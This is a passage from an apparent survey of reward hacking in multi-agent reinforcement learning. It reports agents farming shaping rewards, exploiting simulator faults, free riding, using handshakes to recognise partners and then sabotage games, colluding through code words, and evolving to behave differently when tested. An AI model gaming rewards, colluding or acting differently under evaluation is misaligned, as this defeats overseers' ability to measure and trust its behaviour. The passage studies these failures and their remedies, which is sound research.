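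This remedy works only if the agent sometimes succeeds at the main task, so it is weakest where designers most need a shaping bonus. Zawalski and colleagues call learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard" in most SMAC battles. A damage bonus that depended on victory would give no reward until the first victory. After that, it would still reward a team for removing the shield eight times before killing the enemy.

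### Exploits that need no bonus

Agents can also find exploits when they are rewarded only for winning. Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping. Rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well, until the researchers watched the battles and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the simulator handled the boundary.

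Dharna and colleagues say the agents did this after the shield exploit was patched, but Foerster places it in "the first experiments", so the order of events is unclear. Fixing the shield exploit required a change to the reward, while fixing this one required a change to the environment.

Hide-and-seek produced a longer series of such exploits. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a team of hiders against a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned a team reward for staying hidden, and the seekers earned one for finding them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version of the playground had no outer boundary, and the hiders got a head start. They learned to stay out of sight by grabbing a wall and running backwards with it forever. The OpenAI researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside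 it.

After this, the teams developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But some later strategies relied on faults in the physics simulation. Agents could apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and then "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it passed through the wall and out of the playground.

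Competition gave the agents a reason to find these exploits. Hiders gained little from removing ramps until the seekers had learned to climb them, so testing the hiders against a weak opponent might never have revealed the fault in the wall.

### Free riding under a team reward

A team reward pays idle agents as much as busy ones. In SMAC, it even pays agents whose units are dead.

A shared team reward can encourage useful sacrifices. In another SMAC battle, the agents control six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but far more numerous. The designers had suggested holding a narrow passage. MA-Trace instead learned to send one or two Zealots to draw most of the enemies to the far side of the map and die there, while the others hid in a corner and then attacked from behind. Its median win rate was 91%. An agent rewarded only for the damage it dealt would have little reason to act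 as bait. But under a team reward, an agent that dies through carelessness receives the same reward for a victory as one that sacrificed itself.

Two mechanisms can make an agent idle. One is a conflict of interest. Suppose a task adds 3 to the team's reward, the designer divides that reward equally among four agents, and the agent that does the task incurs a penalty of 1. Its share is only 0.75, so it does better by staying idle, although the team as a whole would gain 2. If each agent received the full team reward instead, the agent doing the task would receive 3, more than the penalty, and the conflict would disappear.

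The other mechanism operates even when agents aren't penalized for effort. Suppose one warehouse robot has learned to deliver 10 crates an hour while a second robot is still clumsy. When the second tries to help, it gets in the way and the total falls to 8. If it had more practice, the pair could deliver 15. But the second robot learns from the team reward that moving earns 8 and standing still earns 10, so it stands still and never gets the practice.

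Sunehag and colleagues described this as the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). When they trained two agents as though they were one, with a single joint reward, one agent sometimes learned a useful policy while the other learned to stay out of its way. They compared it to a soccer team with one strong and one weak scorer, in which the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots usually go worse. Their solution was to approximate the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one term per agent,

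Q(o₁, o₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂),

where oᵢ is what agent i observes and aᵢ is its action. Training fits the sum to the team's results, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This works less well when the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what the other does, since a sum can't represent that.

The lazy robot is a doubtful case of specification gaming, because it would get more reward if it learned to help. An agent that stays idle because its team-mates can do everything is a better candidate, but even then the team may achieve what the designer wanted. The idleness causes problems when a busy team-mate breaks down or the idle agent joins a different team.

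Free riding also occurs in teams of language-model agents, where the 2026 survey lists it among five recurring kinds of reward hacking. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to approach a problem and another carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank steps and left the work to the planner. The researchers estimated each agent's influence from how much its steps changed the reasoning that followed, and found that the reasoning agent had much less than the planner. Instructions against trivial responses helped only partly. The blank steps led to wrong answers, so the reasoning agent seems more like the clumsy robot, which fails to learn its job, than like an agent benefiting from its partner's work.

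### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a way to keep a shaping bonus without giving agents a reason to farm it. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls. In soccer, the potential could depend on how close the ball is to the opponents' goal. The agent would then get no extra reward for touching the ball without moving it, and no lasting gain from moving it back and forth.

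This works because the bonuses cancel. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where the last bonus on the left is the one for step T − 1. Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state therefore earns exactly zero.

In the invented StarCraft battle, the potential can be set to the negative of the enemy's total remaining shield and health points. The team then gains 50 when it removes the shield and loses 50 when the shield recharges. The table compares the undiscounted totals, with the rewards for the kill and the victory unchanged.

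| What the team does | Paid for all damage | Paid for the change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at once | 360 | 360 |
| Removes the shield eight times and never wins | 400 | 50 |
| Removes the shield eight times, then wins | 710 | 360 |

With discounting, the bonus can reward a team for doing nothing. If γ = 0.99 and an untouched shield has a potential of −50, the team receives 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 at every step it leaves the shield alone. Over an endless game, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, the same as the team would get by removing the shield immediately and permanently. In such a game, the bonus adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the agents' return whatever they do. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, so they are equivalent in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues.

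In games that end, the potential must also be zero at every ending, including when time runs out, or the agents can profit from the state they finish in. The second row of the table shows a small example of this, in which a team that never wins keeps 50 for ending with the shield down. Setting the final potential to zero would give all three teams 150 from the bonus, and only the team that never wins would miss the other 210.

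Devlin and Kudenko extended the argument to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). The bonus adds a constant to each agent's return, so it doesn't change which policy is an agent's best reply to the others. The game therefore keeps the same *Nash equilibria*, which are sets of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that the bonus can change which one the agents learn, because it affects which actions they try.

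Suppose two robots can lift a heavy crate together and earn 10 each, or carry small boxes separately and earn 4 each. A robot that goes to the crate alone earns nothing. Lifting together and carrying boxes separately are both equilibria. A potential that is higher near the crate makes both robots more likely to be there at the same time and discover that they can lift it. If the potential is higher near the boxes, they may never discover this, even though the bonus doesn't make carrying boxes more profitable in the long run.

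The guarantee also depends on the underlying reward. If the designer treats SMAC's reward for damage as part of the task and adds a potential-based bonus to it, farming shields remains as rewarding as it was without the bonus.

Developers can also phase out the bonus during training. According to the 2026 survey, the developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct teams of sub-agents, gradually reduced two bonuses for organising the work to zero. In the hypothetical battle with a ten-step recharge and γ = 0.99, finishing the enemy becomes better than farming once the reward for damage falls below about 56% of its original size. However, agents that have learned to farm will discover this only if they still sometimes try to finish a fight.

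### Difference rewards

A potential-based bonus doesn't show which agent contributed to the team's result. *Difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, address this by paying each agent for the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here G is the value the team achieves, a is the combination of all the agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is the actions of every agent except i, and cᵢ is a default for agent i, such as doing nothing or being absent. If three robots deliver 10, 5 and 0 crates without affecting one another, a team reward gives each robot 15, while difference rewards give them 10, 5 and 0.

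The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's value by the same amount. An agent therefore can't increase its difference reward at the team's expense. The bait in the StarCraft battle would also receive proper credit if the team would have lost without it.

This alignment can fail when the designer calculates the difference separately at each step and adds up the results. Suppose any of three robots can open a gate, which is worth 10 to the team. The robot that opens it earns nothing, because another could have done so. But if it first parks where it blocks the others from the controls, only it can open the gate, and doing so earns it 10 even though the team is no better off. Comparing the whole episode with one in which the robot was never present would remove this incentive, since blocking the others can't change the result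 of that episode.

Difference rewards also don't get two robots to go to a heavy crate together, since neither makes any difference by going alone. And they inherit any fault in G. If G is SMAC's shaped reward, each Stalker receives credit for its share of the shield farming, which might help the team farm more efficiently.

The main practical obstacle is calculating what the team would have achieved without the agent. In a simulator, the designer can rerun the episode without the agent, but this takes one extra run per agent. COMA, the method that failed on half of the SMAC tasks, uses a learned prediction instead. It compares the predicted value of an agent's action with the average for the actions the agent could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. Its poor results show that this kind of credit doesn't guarantee good teamwork, though they don't show that the principle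 is wrong.

Calculating these comparisons is especially demanding for teams of language-model agents, where each run may involve long pieces of text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that they are desirable for preventing free riding but that the obvious way of making them takes too much computation. It proposes baselines that require less computation and are suited to each agent's role and to how the team is connected. The designer can often calculate these baselines from text the agents have already produced.

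*The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes use of the agents' communicating in text. A researcher can return to the point just before an agent wrote a message, substitute a different message and let the team continue, provided the record of the run contains everything the agent had seen. Comparing the outcomes gives the message's value without relying on a learned prediction. This is more precise than removing an agent from the team, because it identifies which of the agent's messages helped. But the researcher can't simply rerun the team from an earlier point if it has since sent an email or changed a live database.

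## Recognising the partner: cooperation with some agents, sabotage of others

The agents in the previous section kept the same team-mates throughout. If partners change and the reward depends on who the partner is, an agent can learn to tell partners apart and cooperate only when its information indicates that cooperation will be rewarded. This is called *reward-conditional cooperation*. The clearest cases come from experiments in which agents lost reward for doing well with certain partners. Some agents learned to identify those partners within a few moves and then sabotage the game.

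### Why researchers reward failure with other partners

A program that will work with strangers needs to practise with many kinds of partner. Practising with people is slow and expensive, so researchers train artificial partners, which they want to follow different *conventions*. A convention is a workable way of coordinating on a task, such as keeping left in a corridor. Rewarding partners simply for acting differently doesn't help much, because trivial changes can earn the reward. For example, two cooks may take different routes round a kitchen but divide the work in the same way.

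Cross-play gives a better measure. If players from two separately trained teams can swap places without lowering the score, the differences between the teams don't matter. If the score collapses, the teams may have different conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, start from an objective that trains each new convention π to maximise

J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*).

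Here J(π, π) is the expected score in self-play, J(π, π*) is the expected score in cross-play with π*, the most compatible of the conventions already found, and α is the weight on cross-play. In effect, every reward changes sign when the agent plays with π*.

The designer wants a different but sensible way to play. An agent can often do better on this objective with a *handshake*, an early action whose only use is to reveal who the partner is. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup:

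1. One cook puts a plate in an odd place.
2. A partner from the same training run picks the plate up. Any other partner ignores it and carries on fetching onions.
3. If the plate moves, the two cooks make soup as usual and earn the self-play reward.
4. If the plate stays put, the first cook sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of it. The team then delivers no soup, and the cook avoids the penalty for scoring in cross-play.

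Suppose honest play in an invented game scores 20 in self-play and 18 in cross-play. A handshake lowers the self-play score by 1 point but lets the agent reduce the cross-play score to 0. With α = 1/2, honest play is worth 20 − 9 = 11, and a handshake followed by sabotage is worth 19 − 0 = 19. The agent would gain from any handshake that lowered the self-play score by less than 9 points.

A third option is the kind of convention the designer wanted, which scores 19.5 in self-play and 5 in cross-play. At α = 1/2 it is worth 17, still less than sabotage. It beats both alternatives only if α is between about 0.04 and 0.1, and a designer who doesn't know the scores in advance would struggle to find that range. If the handshake lowered the score by half a point or less, no value of α would make this convention the best of the three.

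Self-play does not discourage the sabotage, because the handshake always succeeds when an agent plays with a copy of itself. The agent's behaviour after a failed handshake therefore has no effect on its self-play score. The handshake plays the same role as the audit signal in the warehouse example, except that the agent produces the handshake itself.

Sarkar and colleagues derive the objective from a more sensible goal, and the derivation reveals where the two part ways. Suppose a designer wants a collection of conventions in which any future partner will find at least one good match. Adding π to the collection raises the expected score of the best match by at least

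p(π) × [J(π, π) − J(π, π*)],

where p(π) is the probability that the future partner follows π. Nobody knows this probability during training, so the objective leaves it out. But p(π) is close to zero for a convention that begins with a plate in an odd place and ends in sabotage if nobody collects it. Such a convention adds almost nothing to the collection, yet it does very well on an objective that ignores p(π).

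### Failing with strangers without sabotage

Agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners even when nobody has rewarded them for failing. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build five coloured stacks, each numbered from 1 to 5. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and they have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit. A perfect score is 25, and researchers usually score a team 0 if it loses all three lives.

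In one early experiment, researchers ran the same learning method many times and kept the ten best two-player agents. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner.

These agents had learned incompatible uses for the same hints. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card in its hand was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. A player that mistakes a suggestion to discard for a suggestion to play may lose a life, and three such mistakes reduce the team's score to zero. No agent benefited from these failures, because training had rewarded them only for high scores.

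Language models may be less prone to this. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) added one copy of Grok 3 Mini to Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Across teams of two to five players, teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and those made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas separately trained Hanabi agents often score lower together than either does with copies of itself. One reason could be that language models have learned from similar human writing and have not practised with a single partner long enough to develop private signals.

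Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It rests on one pair of models, now old, and on ten games for each team size. They also let a team keep its points when it lost its last life, so misunderstandings lowered scores less than they would under the rule that produced the near-zero scores. Neither model had been rewarded for failing with the other, so the experiment doesn't test whether language models would learn handshakes if trained on the cross-play objective.

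### Deliberate losses in Hanabi

Agents with clashing conventions can score near zero without any sabotage, so researchers also have to look at the moves. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. They call each such play a sabotage.

The researchers began with four existing agents. Rank Bot favours hints about numbers, Color Bot favours hints about colours, and Clone Bot imitates human play. The fourth was trained with *off-belief learning*, which discourages agents from giving arbitrary meanings to moves. For each of these, the researchers trained three new agents with a simple version of the cross-play objective. Each new agent played about three quarters of its games with itself for the normal reward, and the rest with the existing agent for the reversed reward. The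 researchers then trained further agents with their own method, ADVERSITY.

| Existing agent | Simple objective: self-play score | Cross-play score | Sabotages per cross-play game | ADVERSITY: self-play score | Cross-play score | Sabotages per cross-play game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 | 24.22 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 24.03 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
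| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 | 23.94 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 24.11 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

Agents trained on the simple objective played well with themselves but threw away nearly every game with the existing agent. They caused 2.67 of the three lives lost per game. The ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, which is close to the even split expected from mutual misunderstanding. When playing with themselves, the off-belief agents played cards that hints had proved unplayable about 0.06 times per game, so the ADVERSITY agents' figures for such plays are close to the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets. The lower count with Color Bot is misleading, because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. Agents paired with Color Bot often played cards about which they had no hints, a terrible way to play that the strict definition doesn't count.

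Having to recognise the partner barely lowered the saboteurs' self-play scores. They scored at most about 0.4 points below the ADVERSITY agents, and other differences between the training methods could account for part of that gap.

The agents also sabotaged games with partners they had never met, an average of 1.57 times per game. Training had reversed the reward with only one partner, but the agents had apparently learned to sabotage anyone who didn't play like a copy of themselves. Testing agents with partners held out of training can therefore reveal sabotage. The pattern had exceptions. In the cross-play scores that Cui and colleagues published, two of the four kinds of saboteur still scored about 10 with Rank Bot.

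ADVERSITY makes the handshake uninformative. Because players can't see their own cards, the same sequence of hints and plays is consistent with many different deals. At each training step, ADVERSITY keeps the agent's observations but generates a new deal and history that fit them.

With a probability that starts at 25% and falls to zero at later stages, the program invents a history in which the existing agent made all the earlier moves, lets that agent choose the next move, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, it attributes the earlier moves to a previous version of the new agent, lets a copy of the new agent choose the next move, and leaves the reward unchanged. The new agent has observed the same things in both cases, so it can't use the success or failure of a handshake to predict whether cooperation or sabotage will be rewarded.

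The resulting agents failed only with certain partners. The one trained to differ from Rank Bot scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with Color Bot and with the off-belief agent. The equivalent agent trained with the simple objective scored about 1 or less with all three. ADVERSITY also tended to find the same convention each time. Agents from separate runs against Rank Bot scored 24.09 when paired with each other, compared with 0.64 for the simple objective. But agents from separate runs against Color Bot scored only 10.93 when paired, and those from separate runs against the off-belief agent scored 8.33, so they had still settled on partly incompatible conventions.

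The method assumes that players take turns, that everyone sees every move, and that the game hides enough information for the program to invent alternative histories. It also needs a simulator that can continue from an invented deal, and a lot of computing power. Cui and colleagues say they have no general way to detect sabotage. Counting unplayable cards works in Hanabi because some moves are clearly bad given what a player knows. An equivalent count would be much harder to define in a warehouse, where a robot might have a good reason to stop in an aisle.

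### Changing the partner without notice

In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so an invented history cannot disguise a failed handshake, such as a plate still lying where one of them left it. Sarkar and colleagues therefore developed a different remedy, *mixed-play*, as part of an algorithm called CoMeDi. Each mixed-play game starts with a period of random length in which every player's move follows either the new convention or the old one, chosen at random. The game then switches without notice to pure self-play, and only this later part counts towards training. A cook that finds its plate untouched may still be about to earn the normal reward, which it could lose by sabotaging the game.

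The full objective adds the mixed-play score, J_M, with its own weight β:

J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*).

In the invented game, suppose an honest agent scores 10 in the self-play part of a mixed-play game. An agent that relies on a handshake scores 4, because its handshake often fails and it keeps sabotaging after the switch. Honest play is now worth 11 + 10β and sabotage is worth 19 + 4β, so honest play is worth more when β is above about 1.33.

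Sarkar and colleagues tested the idea in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and each must move one or two places per turn. They score for landing on the same position, and a player who steps off the line ends the game with a penalty. A game lasts two turns, and a perfect score is 2. The players see the result of the first move before making the second, so they can use the first as a handshake.

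Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. Stepping off is a bad move with any partner, so it is good evidence of sabotage. The agents also scored only 1.62 in self-play, so they seem to have given up points to identify each other. With a mixed-play weight of β = 0.5, no player stepped off and the self-play score rose to 2.00. With β = 1, no player stepped off either, but the new convention followed the same path as the old one in 24% of games. Too much weight on mixed-play therefore brings back the problem that the cross-play objective was supposed to solve.

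The researchers then asked 25 people to play Overcooked with four agents in two kitchens. Two of the agents had learned from collections of eight conventions, one trained with mixed-play and the other without. In a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks easily get in each other's way, people averaged 3.68 with the mixed-play agent, 2.48 with the one trained without it, and 2.08 with an agent trained only in self-play. In a smaller kitchen, they averaged 4.72 with the mixed-play agent and 4.28 with the one trained without it. Sarkar and colleagues also report better-than-human performance, because people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. That benchmark is weak because it comes from a single expert playing in person with a separate group of eight people.

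The study is good evidence that mixed-play produces more useful training partners. It doesn't show that those partners had stopped using handshakes, because people played with an agent trained with the whole collection rather than with the partners themselves. Such an agent could do well even if a few of its training partners were saboteurs.

Mixed-play also assumes that repeating a handshake reduces the agents' reward. In a game where messages carry no penalty, two agents could exchange a password at every step, notice the switch to self-play at once and start cooperating. In the invented game, such a password would raise the saboteur's self-play score to 20. If it also raised the saboteur's mixed-play score from 4 to 9, honest play would score higher overall only when β was above 9. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest removing unnecessary messages or penalising them.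 Neither is easy when agents need to communicate to do their work.

### Requiring behaviour that would suit some partner

Hiding the partner's identity can't prevent sabotage that doesn't depend on it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each make a single move, at the same time, and receive the same reward:

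| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the existing convention is for Row to play B and Column to play E. A sensible alternative is for Row to play A and Column to play C, which scores 1 in self-play. In cross-play it scores 0 whichever player comes from the new team, so it is worth 1 under the cross-play objective. If Column plays D instead of C, the self-play score falls to 0.9 and the average cross-play score to −0.5. With α = 1/2, the new convention is worth 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. Column therefore learns to play D, although C earns more whatever Row does. Neither player has time for a handshake or observes anything that could reveal who the partner is.

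Lauffer and colleagues propose to rule out such behaviour by accepting a policy only if it is a best reply to at least one policy that a partner could follow. C and E pass this test, but D fails because no choice by Row makes it Column's best move. The constraint also excludes harmless policies that are slightly suboptimal against every partner.

Checking a policy against every possible partner would be impractical, so the researchers approximate the constraint with an algorithm called Rational Policy Gradient. Each agent trains mainly to score well with a partner called a *manipulator*. The manipulator optimises the cross-play objective, but only by influencing what the agent learns, much as LOLA accounts for an opponent's learning. For example, it might lead one agent towards red coins and another towards green ones without giving either a reason to lose on purpose. The researchers discard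 the manipulators after training. They apply the same idea to several other methods, including PAIRED, which is discussed two sections later.

Their results in a small Overcooked kitchen cast doubt on CoMeDi, the earlier remedy. Agents trained on the plain cross-play objective scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, while CoMeDi agents scored 220 and 2. In the videos, agents from both methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both settings.

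The researchers also tried a game in which two players collect red or green coins and earn a reward when they meet and present the same colour. They added a corner square that reduced both players' reward by 0.1 for every step either of them spent there. CoMeDi agents learned to use this square in cross-play, while the new agents avoided it. In the original version of the game, new agents that had collected different colours then looked for a matching coin, so they still earned some reward together.

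These findings don't necessarily conflict with the success of mixed-play in Balance Beam. The effect of mixed-play depends on the weight β, and a weight that prevents sabotage in a two-turn game may be too low for a long kitchen game. The user must choose β, so a poor result could reflect that choice as well as the method.

Lauffer and colleagues claim that their method eliminates self-sabotage. One reason for caution is that a policy can satisfy their constraint and still contain a handshake. For example, a partner might ruin the game unless it sees a plate in an odd place. The best reply is to put the plate there and then cooperate. The handshake never fails with this partner, so a policy that would sabotage the game after a failed handshake is as good a reply as one that wouldn't. The constraint rules out moves that aren't part of a best reply to any partner, but it doesn't restrict behaviour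 in situations that never arise with the chosen partner.

The algorithm also gives agents a small reward for scoring well with one another, so they have a direct reason not to sabotage cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues added this reward so that agents wouldn't find each other's behaviour completely unfamiliar, and they report that larger amounts of it make agents better at working with varied partners. This reward may account for part of the perfect cross-play score. They say they have no formal guarantee that training produces policies that meet the constraint. Training also took about three times as long as with the plain objective.

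The perfect score is also awkward because the method was supposed to find incompatible conventions and found none in this kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real diversity and that only sabotage would produce a low cross-play score. But in another experiment, they trained an agent in self-play that always moved clockwise round its partner. When they used their method to search for a partner with which it would do badly, they found one that moved anticlockwise. Each waited for the other to get out of the way, and the pair scored 4.6 instead of 240. Both ways of moving are sensible, so two conventions can clash badly in that kitchen without any sabotage. The agents that scored 240 together may have learned to adapt to each other.

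| Remedy | Main idea | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ADVERSITY | Reinterpret the past so that the agent can't infer its partner's identity | Hidden information, public moves, turn-taking and a simulator |
| CoMeDi | Switch to self-play without notice | Repeating a handshake is costly |
| Rational Policy Gradient | Allow only policies that are a best reply to some partner | Training approximates the constraint well, including after a failed handshake |

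### Code words in the prisoner's dilemma

People were writing handshakes, which let programs recognise their partners, into programs long before agents learned them. In 2004, researchers held a contest to mark the twentieth anniversary of two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat had won both. In the new contest, each program played every other program, and the one with the highest total score won. The organisers added noise that occasionally reversed a program's chosen move, and they invited researchers to enter more than one program.

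A team from the University of Southampton entered a group of programs that could recognise one another in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, and members of the group took the top three places. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the design. Every program in the group opened with the same fixed sequence of moves. If its opponent did the same, the program treated it as a team-mate. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders for the rest of the game. When they met the team's chosen leader, they kept cooperating while the leader defected.

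The payoffs were the same as in the first section's table. In a 200-round game, ignoring noise and the opening moves, a leader that exploits an ordinary member of its team earns 5 × 200 = 1,000 points, compared with 600 for mutual cooperation. An outsider that ends up in mutual defection with the same member earns only 200. With four ordinary members, the leader therefore gains 3,200 points on such an outsider. In one of Rogers and colleagues' test tournaments, with 18 outsiders and a team of five, a program that achieved mutual cooperation in all 23 of its games would have earned 13,800 points.

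Noise makes the code word less reliable. If one move in ten goes wrong, an eight-move code word arrives intact only about 43% of the time. A shorter one would arrive intact more often, but outsiders would be more likely to match it by accident. The Southampton team treated this as a problem of sending a message over a noisy line, and used error-correcting codes so that programs could recognise a slightly garbled code word.

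The University of Southampton (2004) announced the result as a win for a solution that "allows computer agents to collude". Whether it was gaming depends on the purpose of the contest. The team followed the rules, which explicitly allowed several entries, but a high score no longer showed that the winning program played well with programs outside its team. In the version that Rogers and colleagues tested, the leader played tit-for-tat with outsiders, so its advantage over other tit-for-tat players came from its team-mates.

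The ordinary members also differ from the Hanabi saboteurs in that people programmed them to give up their own points for the leader. A learning agent rewarded only for its own score would stop cooperating with a leader that always defected, since it would earn 1 per round instead of 0 by defecting too. Agents could learn this arrangement only if the leader's success were part of their own reward.

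### Organisms that recognised a test

An agent can also recognise when it is being tested, much as a saboteur recognises an agent that is not its partner. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Charles Ofria's work on digital evolution. Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

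Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. They didn't need to understand that they were in a test, because only mutants that happened to respond this way survived.

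Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This removed the clue, much as ADVERSITY does, but didn't completely solve the problem. Some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped replication rates from rising by tracking them in the main population and removing any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors had.

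## Rewards that agents pay each other: incentives, threats, contracts and taxes

In the partner recognition experiments, the designer decided when cooperation would earn a reward, but agents can also reward each other. An agent that rewards another for help has to choose the condition for the reward, as a designer does, and the other agent can learn to meet that condition without helping.

Much of the research on such payments uses Cleanup, a game that Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2018. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow near a river that keeps filling with waste, and they stop growing when there is too much of it. Agents earn nothing for removing waste, and they can't eat while they are away cleaning. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) start each episode with so much waste that no apples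 grow until an agent cleans the river. An agent that waits where the apples grow then benefits from the cleaning without doing any.

Suppose that in a simplified version with two agents, nobody can eat unless someone cleans. If one agent removes 100 pieces of waste, the other can eat 20 apples, for a reward of 20. A payment of 0.1 per piece gives the cleaner 10 and leaves the eater with 10. Any total payment between 0 and 20 leaves both agents better off than if the river stayed dirty, so they have a reason to trade, but it isn't obvious how much the eater should pay.

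The condition "a piece of waste removed" is fairly safe here because waste appears by itself. If agents could pollute the river, a cleaner could earn more by dumping waste back in and removing it again, much as the StarCraft agents let shields recharge.

### Gifts

Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup proposed a payment scheme in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) in which each agent has an extra action that gives some reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) includes two versions of this scheme. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. In budget gifting, each agent can give away up to a fixed amount per episode without reducing its own reward.

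Budget gifts are easy to exploit. Two agents that each have a budget of 5 can give each other the full amount and raise their combined reward by 10 without cleaning anything. A designer who tracked total reward, including gifts, would see an improvement. Zero-sum gifts don't have this problem, because they cancel out in the total.

A selfish agent has little reason to make a zero-sum gift. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that such gifts add no new pure-strategy Nash equilibria (equilibria in which no agent randomises) to a game played once. All agents act at the same time, so a gift comes too late to influence the recipient's choice and only reduces the giver's reward.

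This result is proved only for a single round, so *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) goes too far in citing it as proof that gifting can't change a game's basic incentives. In a repeated game, as *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* points out, one agent's behaviour can depend on whether it has received a gift. This makes both honest trade and threats possible. In the simplified river game, a cleaner could refuse to work until the other agent promised it 19 of the 20 units of reward. The other agent would still do better by handing over the 19 units than by going without apples.

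Gifts may also help while agents are learning. In a *stag hunt*, two agents can hunt together for a large reward or forage separately for a smaller but safer one, and an agent that hunts alone gets nothing. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* reports that agents often learn to forage when they can't make gifts, and argues that a gift can make hunting less risky for the partner. But Christoffersen and colleagues found that gifting did no better than separate training in their own stag hunt, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

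### Learned incentives

A gift usually changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes. Standard reinforcement learning gives an action credit only for what follows in the same episode, so it rarely discovers that a gift was worthwhile. Yang and colleagues designed an agent called LIO (for "Learning to Incentivize Others") to get around this. Besides its ordinary policy, each LIO agent has an *incentive function*, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others do, and sets a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

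1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus any incentives from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus α times the amount it paid in the first.

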